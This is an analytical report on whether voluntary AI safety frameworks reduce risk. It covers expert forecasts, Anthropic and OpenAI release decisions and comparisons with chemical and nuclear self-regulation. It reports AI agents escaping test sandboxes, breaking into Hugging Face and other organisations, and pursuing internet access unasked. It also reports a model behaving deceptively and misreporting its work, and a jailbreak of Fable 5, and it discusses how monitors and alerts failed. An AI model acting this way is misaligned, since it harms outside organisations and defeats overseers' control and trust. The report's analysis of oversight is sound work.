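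This is only modest evidence that generalists are better judges. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the groups kept the same order more than three-quarters of the time when Parry and colleagues resampled their data. The superforecasters' advantage was also in predicting how many novices would succeed, rather than how much models would help them. Their median forecasts imply that models would double a novice's chance of success, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third. The trial found no increase. The virologists may therefore have been closer on uplift, which matters more for capability thresholds, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed.

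The trial can't show who was right about safeguards, because it tested models without their safety classifiers. But it is evidence about how much risk safeguards could remove. If forecasters overestimate how much a model helps novices, they will also overestimate how many deaths a filter prevents, even if they are right about the share of attackers it stops.

Forecasters have also underestimated what models can do. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study thought that no model would match the best team of virologists on a test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The forecasters in the trial study, by contrast, were too quick to expect practical help. Because experts have erred in both directions, we can't correct their estimates simply by moving them all up or all down.

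Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Thirty of them did not change their estimate, and nine raised it. A small change is reasonable after one trial that covered only part of the route to an outbreak. When they imagined a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices with models succeeded and only 5 per cent of the others did, the median rose to 0.7 per cent. This increase was much smaller than the fivefold difference in success rates, so they evidently saw laboratory skill as only one of the obstacles. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak also included accidental releases, which a filter on a chatbot would do little to prevent.

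### How far to trust the estimates

Two estimates from the 2025 study are hard to reconcile. The median expert gave a risk of 1.5 per cent if a model matched the best virologists on a written test, but only 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The second scenario sounds much more dangerous. The experts may have thought that a model with such a test score would help people make worse pathogens than influenza, or the figures may be too imprecise for a meaningful comparison.

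The forecast of 1.5 per cent also didn't reappear once a model had met the condition attached to it. Parry and colleagues began their work after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median forecast of their 77 participants was again 0.3 per cent. They asked a different group a slightly different question, and some participants may have expected companies to respond with stronger safeguards. But people may also raise their estimates more when asked to imagine one alarming ability than when a model acquires it.

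Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind, could also affect the estimates for safeguards. After putting the normal risk at 0.3 per cent, an expert hears that companies and governments have responded to the danger from AI. An answer slightly above 0.3 per cent then comes naturally, whether or not the expert has thought about how filters fail. Researchers could check for this by asking a separate group only about the world with safeguards.

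The Delphi study may have had a similar problem. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels of harm might give 20 to each, which is close to the panel's average for catastrophes from dangerous capabilities. The panel's average severity for that risk was well above the middle of the scale, so the panel did not simply split its points evenly. Still, an expert who thought a catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance may have felt some pressure to give it more than the corresponding tenth of a point.

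How the experts were chosen also matters. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves, and 163 of the 826 invited experts they could track completed the survey. They warn that volunteers may be more worried about AI than their peers, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Only nine panel members said they worked for a frontier AI company, so few can have known much about unpublished safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of its experts from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which could also attract worried people. But its superforecasters, who qualified through their record of forecasting geopolitics, gave answers similar to the experts'.

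The median also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. The range was much narrower in the second survey. By then the participants had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so they may have learned from the evidence or just moved towards the group.

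Such epidemics are too rare for the events of 2028 to show whether 0.3 or 1.5 per cent was the better estimate. But researchers can score forecasts about smaller events. They could ask experts how many hours testers will need to find a universal jailbreak in the next test of a chatbot's filters, and what share of suspicious test orders DNA suppliers will catch. The forecast of 0.4 per cent would deserve more trust if the people who made it did well on questions like these.

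## What release decisions and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

By autumn 2026, developers had made several decisions about dangerous models, and some of their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Unlike forecasts about 2028, these cases can already be examined. To work out what each case shows about a framework, it helps to ask what the framework required, what the developer did, whether the developer would have done the same without it, and whether the decision plausibly avoided any harm.

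The third question is usually the hardest, because a developer may restrict a model out of fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, or because its staff are worried. The best evidence therefore comes from decisions that a company would rarely make for other reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that we start with a 50 per cent estimate that a framework influences a company's decisions. If the company would restrict a certain model 95 per cent of the time under an influential framework and 70 per cent otherwise, seeing it do so should raise our estimate only to 58 per cent. If it would take some very expensive step 50 per cent of the time under an influential framework and 10 per cent otherwise, seeing that step should raise our estimate to 83 per cent.

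### Biological safeguards in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached a threshold or, as Anthropic explained, if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4 was enough to trigger this requirement. The company had started preparing the safeguards earlier, when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them.

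Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together, but applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 and released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard. A general wish to look careful does not explain the difference, because Anthropic had the same reputation to protect with both models. A company with no written policy might also have protected its more capable model more heavily, but it would have had less reason to build expensive safeguards in advance or to apply them before it knew they were necessary. The framework probably affected when Anthropic acted, and perhaps how strong the safeguards were.

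The harm avoided was probably small, since novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues gained no large advantage from unfiltered models of similar ability. Even so, a small cut in the chance of a very deadly attack could be worthwhile.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology as a precaution. Its framework required stronger safeguards at that level, and OpenAI had described its preparations a month earlier. OpenAI cites those preparations in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) as an example of the framework guiding its conduct. This is weak evidence, because a company has an obvious reason to credit its own policy. OpenAI may also not have wanted to look less careful than its rival Anthropic, which had activated its own safeguards in May.

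OpenAI's decision may have prevented more harm than Anthropic's, simply because it came second. Someone blocked by Anthropic could no longer just turn to ChatGPT, although they could still use models from companies without frameworks, which limited the benefit.

### Two restricted cyber models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. MacRumors (2026) attributes the restriction to the model's potential to both find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for hacking ability at the time, so the restriction is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up sales for safety even when its framework has no rule requiring it.

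It is easier to imagine that harm was avoided here than in biology, because the model could already do much of the dangerous work itself. The partners, which included Apple, also had time to fix flaws before attackers got a similar tool. But their head start may have been short, because in the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did somewhat worse in the same simulated attack.

OpenAI's framework has cyber thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*).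 The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level, which is much easier than showing that they work.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in GPT-6 Astra, then in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI slowed some of its work that summer, but it was also reacting to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table separates the two reasons as far as OpenAI's announcements allow.

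| OpenAI's step | When | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Immediately after it linked the break-in to its models | The break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks, as announced on 18 August | Mainly the break-in |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August | Astra's suspected Critical ability |
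| Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | From 7 August | Astra's suspected Critical ability |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | From its release in September | The Critical rating, and possibly outside pressure |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the slowdown. The framework's influence is clearest in the monitoring rules. For other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI required monitoring of training and evaluations that involved tools. Once it suspected that Astra had Critical ability, it extended the requirement to every use of tools by that model. The break-in alone would not explain why Astra got a stricter rule. The rule was also expensive, since monitoring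 adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The slowdown was partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted the largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. Its announcements don't make clear when it specified the standards that the framework required, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the word "halt" constrained it.

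The framework is less clearly the cause of the limits on access. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold, and DW reports that OpenAI had already received a request to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. OpenAI could well have restricted access to Astra even without a framework.

These measures plausibly prevented some harm, because Astra's abilities were real and many people would have had access to them. In OpenAI's tests with known kinds of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the models' own refusals, not requests blocked by separate filters. The protection may be temporary, because OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to be capable of similar attacks soon.

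### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for solutions to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but the attack did not raise their scores.

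This was far from a catastrophe, but the framework contributed to the danger. A developer that relies on capability thresholds has to measure dangerous abilities, and it can't measure hacking ability properly if the model refuses to hack. OpenAI had therefore switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as KQED explains in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A full estimate of how much a framework lowers risk has to subtract any risk its tests add.

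OpenAI could still have monitored the agents, because a monitor that stops a model only when it leaves the test environment does not affect its score on legitimate hacking tasks. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these evaluations.

It is unclear whether the framework required more. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, which according to Nolan triggers tighter security, protection against misuse after release, and protection against misaligned behaviour when the company uses the model heavily for its own research. A test of an unreleased research model does not clearly fall under any of these. The misalignment requirement had already been disputed in February. OpenAI argued that it applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, but acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the wording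 was "ambiguous". The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days, so they seem to qualify even under OpenAI's narrower reading.

Several outside experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, which should have triggered the halt. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether they had, and it later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical. One of the experts, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. If people can't agree whether a model that can break into another company has crossed the highest cyber threshold, the threshold is too vague to be a dependable trigger.

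Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT setup and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during this kind of test. It also calculated that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But during its investigation, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve that system's detection of this type of behaviour. In September it went further and claimed that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the incident. Both the monitoring estimate and the September claim rest on OpenAI's own retrospective tests.

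An alert also has to reach someone who understands it and can stop the run. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A threshold's effect on risk therefore depends partly on whether people respond in time, which tests of monitors don't measure.

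MacRumors notes that Anthropic then found Claude had done something similar. According to Anadolu Agency, its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic also had some warning. KQED reports that a researcher that month had challenged an early version of Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. It did so, then built a route to the wider internet without being asked. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold that spring, so the models' hacking ability could not trigger any required safeguard for these tests.

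Models from both companies attacked outsiders without either company having to break a clear promise. Following the frameworks perfectly might not have prevented these incidents, so they are stronger evidence about the frameworks than a broken promise would be. OpenAI seems to accept this. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it is rewriting its framework and plans to cover training as well as deployment.

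### The order to suspend Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with its strongest safeguards so far, and a less restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls for this kind of regulation.

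Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a widely used model. Neither of the company's statements mentions its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third question is easy to answer in this case because Anthropic complied under protest and would clearly have kept the model available without the directive.

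It is less clear whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, anyone who wanted this particular help could have got it elsewhere, and blocking it on Fable 5 made almost no difference. The suspension would have been more useful if Fable 5 had a universal jailbreak that gave access to its more advanced abilities. Nobody had found one after thousands of hours of testing, but that doesn't prove none existed.

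Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but it reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

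The order showed that a government can stop a release within hours even when the developer believes its safeguards are good enough, which a voluntary framework cannot do. But it was a poor example of how to make that decision, because the government's letter gave no details of its concern and there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs to use them, and how easy they are to obtain. The technique that led to the suspension would have scored low on the first criterion.

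### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done. Rai (2026) also reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor.

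The framework could have required this decision. GPT-6.1 Astra was a successor to a model rated Critical for hacking ability, and OpenAI requires models at that level to have safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself, including a very high standard of alignment. But Jain's stated reasons concern the model's behaviour towards users, and press accounts of the decision mention neither a threshold nor the Preparedness Framework.

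Recent incidents are a more direct explanation for the decision, since they involved the same kind of behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several, including agents that had targeted two US government websites and broken into Australia's public health insurance system. Shortly before the decision, OpenAI had also paused tool use by its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its network restrictions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

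OpenAI also faced outside pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly called for slower development, so releasing a model with known problems a few weeks later would have been embarrassing. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers may not trust an agent that misreports its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had improved at finishing difficult tasks, so OpenAI did give up a useful improvement by not releasing it.

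OpenAI probably held back GPT-6 Astra's successor because it did worse in tests. Public criticism alone would have been a reason to delay both models, yet OpenAI released Astra at the beginning of September, when the Hugging Face break-in was already public. The incidents best explain why poor test results were now enough to stop a release. If so, the framework deserves less credit than the incidents, though without the work it started, OpenAI might not have had the staff, tests and procedures to reach the decision.

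OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the record of its decision, including which rule the model failed and when the company adopted it. If the rule predated July and was part of the framework, the framework would deserve considerably more credit.

### Avoided harm and incomplete records

The incidents support firmer conclusions than the releases do. A single break-in during a test proves that a developer's safeguards left a gap. But if a developer restricts a model and nothing bad happens, the restriction may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have been planning one.

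A blocked request doesn't prove that harm was prevented either, because most people who trigger a filter are not about to commit a crime. The evidence that a decision changed a developer's behaviour is therefore better than the evidence that it prevented harm. For Opus 4, we can be fairly confident that Anthropic applied stronger safeguards because of its policy, but we can only guess whether anyone would otherwise have misused the model.

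Developers also write most of the record. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research (2026), which published the same investigation, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigation did not cover the May warnings or the week after 13 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

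A developer's account of an incident is more credible where it makes the developer look bad. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing the missed warnings in May, so its account of them is probably true. Outsiders have more reason to ask for independent confirmation of its claim that existing production safeguards would have prevented the break-in, because that claim helps to justify releasing later models.

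Counting public incidents by company would be misleading for a similar reason, because the companies that investigate and disclose the most could look the most dangerous. When KQED reported on the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed containment failures. Other companies may have had fewer failures, not looked for them, or not made them public. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

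METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators with that access could test whether the July version of OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face evaluation.

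## What voluntary safety programmes achieved in other industries

Few AI incidents are public, and developers wrote most of the accounts of them. Some other industries have run voluntary safety programmes for decades, and researchers have compared members with non-members using data that companies must report to the government. The best-studied programme seems to have reduced accidents, at least in its early years, but not pollution.

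### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of six codes containing more than 100 management practices. All of the association's members had to adopt it. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association could expel those that persistently ignored the codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that it had never done so.

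The codes specified practices rather than results. For example, a member had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but chose its own target, and King and Lenox note that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. A company could therefore follow the code while doing almost nothing for people living near its plants. An AI developer that sets its own risk tolerance has similar freedom.

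King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, about a third of which belonged to member companies. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler models, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in models that controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

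Total toxicity-weighted emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the same period, but this trend alone does not show that Responsible Care caused the fall.

Comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because companies choose whether to join. King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more, than other companies in their branch of the industry. The programme will look worse than it is if companies join because they struggle to cut pollution, and better than it is if they join because they were going to cut it anyway.

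*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to remove this bias, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of its methods uses what happens at a company's other plants. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join, but the pressure shouldn't directly affect pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Changes in pollution in Louisiana that follow Dow's joining are therefore more likely to be caused by the programme.

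Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, enough to cancel more than three years of the average decline. Their method would give a biased estimate if Dow carried cleaner techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana, but the bias would make the programme look better than it was. However, in an earlier draft based on 2,735 plants, they found no average change in pollution per employee, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the analysis. The evidence that the programme didn't cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

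Membership could have increased pollution by reassuring outsiders. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code makes it harder for them to tell good companies from bad ones, so a heavy polluter can join and face less pressure. A safety framework that gives false reassurance could likewise reduce the pressure on an AI developer.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The programme's effect on accidents looks much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that plants had to report to the federal workplace safety agency, which according to their presentation of the work means at least one death or three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent.

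The size of this effect is uncertain. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same. For accidents that involved process safety or broke the programme's codes, the estimated fall was 5.75 per 100 plants. That is almost twice the first estimate for all accidents, although accidents of this kind should be only some of the total. All three estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents, but none deserves much weight on its own.

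The benefit may also have been temporary. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) used a similar method on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. Members may have made the easy improvements early, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

Responsible Care may have worked better for accidents than for pollution because an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its equipment, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Li and colleagues suggest that safety is in every plant's own interest. If so, members may have followed the advice on accidents without being forced to, because they found it useful.

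The programme later added outside checks. In 1992 campaigners had called 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information. From 2005, every member therefore had to be certified by an independent auditor.

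Third-party certification had no detectable effect either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants and found no significant change in accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no significant change in emissions at 821 plants. The auditors certified management practices, which a company can document well while still polluting. Government rules had also caught up with the programme by then, so certification may have had less to add.

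### Nuclear operators and offshore platforms

People who think self-regulation can work often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant, and its ratings affect what the plant pays for insurance. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its own assessment to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

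In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. That success is hard to quantify because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so later improvements can't all be attributed to INPO.

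It is also hard to tell how much offshore safety cases reduced risk. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to submit a written safety case for each installation. The rule covered the whole British industry, and the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator. Even a large fall in accidents afterwards would not show how much was due to the safety cases, the new regulator or the shock of the disaster. Safety cases may well have helped, but an AI developer can't use the British experience to estimate how much risk it would remove by writing one.

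### Laws that require companies to write their own plans

A government can also require a company to plan without telling it what the plan must achieve. Coglianese and Nash explain in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that this approach uses managers' knowledge of their own plants. Massachusetts, for example, required manufacturers to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but not to meet an emissions limit.

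*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those in the 14 states that adopted such regulations in the 1990s with those elsewhere. Plants under the regulations reduced the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. Bennear measured pounds of chemicals rather than harm, so replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a dangerous one would count as an improvement.

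Speir notes in *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book to which Bennear contributed, that releases were already lower in these states before the laws took effect. A steady difference in levels wouldn't explain why releases then fell faster there, but it suggests that the states differed in other ways. If companies there already faced more public pressure, for instance, that could explain some of the later improvement.

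The closest equivalent for accidents is a federal rule that requires chemical plants to plan for their hazards and describe a worst-case release. According to Speir, whether the rule had improved safety was still an open question in 2007.

Speir also describes research by Robert Kagan on 14 pulp mills. The largest improvements over time came when governments tightened their standards. But among mills under similar rules, those whose managers were most committed to the environment released only a quarter to a third as much water pollution as those whose managers complied reluctantly. Kagan's team classified the managers from interviews before looking at the pollution data, so the data could not have influenced the classifications. This pattern fits Holden Karnofsky's view that a framework works mainly when staff take it seriously, though nobody has shown that a written policy can make reluctant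 managers more committed.

### What separated the programmes

The table compares the programmes on who checked them and what happened to companies that fell short.

| Programme | Outside checks | Consequence of falling short | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution before 2002 | None at first, then reviews by other members | Expulsion, apparently never used | No reduction, possibly an increase |
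| Responsible Care, accidents before 2002 | The same | The same | Fewer accidents, probably mostly early on |
| Responsible Care after 2005 | Independent certification | Loss of membership possible | No detectable further gain |
| INPO | Inspections by peers | Higher insurance costs, action by the regulator | Judged successful, but with no comparison group |
| State planning laws | Varied by state | Legal penalties possible | Larger falls in toxic releases |

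Members of both Responsible Care and INPO had reason to fear one another's accidents. After Bhopal, people who lived far from a chemical plant made little distinction between chemical companies. This shared risk helped create Responsible Care but didn't make its members pollute less. King and Lenox argue that the association was protecting a common reputation, which it could do by improving the industry's image as well as by reducing pollution.

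Sanctions are a more promising explanation. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and on impartial checks. INPO and the planning laws had such pressure behind them. The early fall in chemical accidents is an exception, which suggests that programmes need less outside pressure when their members suffer from their own failures.

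Sanctions also depend on what outsiders can measure, because the threat of a penalty gives a company little reason to fix a problem that nobody else can detect. King and Lenox suggest that sanctions should come from outsiders who know enough to judge individual companies, but warn that this knowledge may be very hard to get. Their own study relied on unusually thorough public reporting, and they think a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

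Insurers have sometimes both checked companies' safety and pressed them to improve it. Speir recounts that after a boiler explosion killed more than 1,200 steamboat passengers in 1865, an American insurer began to require boiler inspections and paid for research that led to safer designs. Companies later wanted lower premiums in return for joining a voluntary scheme for chemical risks, but insurers refused because the risk was too unclear.

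### How far the comparison extends to AI

Chemical accidents were common enough for a change in their rate to be measurable. At the rate implied by the larger estimate, about 4.3 a year per 100 plants, 3,000 plants would have some 130 serious accidents a year without the programme. Twelve AI developers with the same accident rate would have about 1.5 in total over three years, or 0.5 with a programme as effective as Responsible Care at its best. That difference is too small to show whether the programme had worked.

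Even the chemical industry studies provide little evidence about catastrophes. They count an accident that puts three workers in hospital the same as one that kills a hundred people, and no study could test whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. Preventing small accidents helps to prevent large ones only if they have the same causes. That may be true of AI agents that escape from test environments, since a gap that lets an agent reach another company's servers could also let it do something much worse. It is less likely to be true of biological weapons, where there are hardly any small attacks to learn from.

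Chemical plants and reactors also change slowly, so an inspector who learns why one valve failed can look for the same fault elsewhere for years. An AI developer may replace its leading model within months, and a monitor that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. People trying to misuse a model also look for ways around its safeguards, a problem that does not arise when repairing a leaking valve. A safeguard's past success is therefore weaker evidence that it will keep working in AI than in chemicals. Certification once every three years, as in Responsible Care, would miss most new models.

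INPO's example is also hard for the leading AI developers to copy because they compete fiercely. King and Lenox note that INPO had few members and that government regulation limited competition between them. The leading AI developers are also few, but one of them may look self-interested if it reports a rival's weakness and may lose customers if it admits its own. They also lack a regulator with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut a plant, although European and Californian laws now give frameworks some legal force.

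The difference between pollution and accidents depends on who bears the harm, so it should still matter for AI. A developer loses a great deal if someone steals its weights or its agents damage its own systems, so shared advice may be enough to improve its defences. A biological attack would mostly harm strangers. It might ruin the developer too, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, and the harm could be far greater. The chemical industry's record therefore gives the least reason to rely on voluntary promises when they cover safeguards against that kind of misuse.

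The studies of Responsible Care measured the effect of joining, and some members evidently ignored the codes, so the studies do not directly test what frameworks would achieve if developers followed them. Stricter compliance might have produced better results. But the codes let each company decide how much pollution to cut, so even perfect compliance would not have guaranteed large cuts. Frameworks that let a developer decide when its safeguards are sufficient have the same weakness, and an auditor who checks only that the developer followed its own procedure would not fix it.

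## Indirect routes by which a voluntary framework might lower risk

A framework could lower risk even if its safeguards turn out to be weak. If a company writes down what it will do about a dangerous model, its engineers may start that work earlier, and rivals and legislators have something to copy. The people who proposed frameworks counted on these effects from the beginning.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained the theory in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his example, the "if" is a model that gives a malicious novice a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice has a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the developer must reliably stop such people from getting the model's help and keep terrorists from obtaining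 the weights. If it can't, it should not release the model or even store it.

People who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can both accept this promise, because the sceptics expect to have to run only some tests. Karnofsky thought voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low. He hoped companies would experiment for a year or two, standards and outside audits would follow, and governments could then require what had proved practical.

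### Earlier work on safeguards

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it listed stronger safeguards first among the old policy's successes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons without something very like the policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of it. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep their running costs low, while other staff dealt with customers the classifiers had wrongly blocked and persuaded partners to run them too. These people had different managers and other priorities, and a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate.

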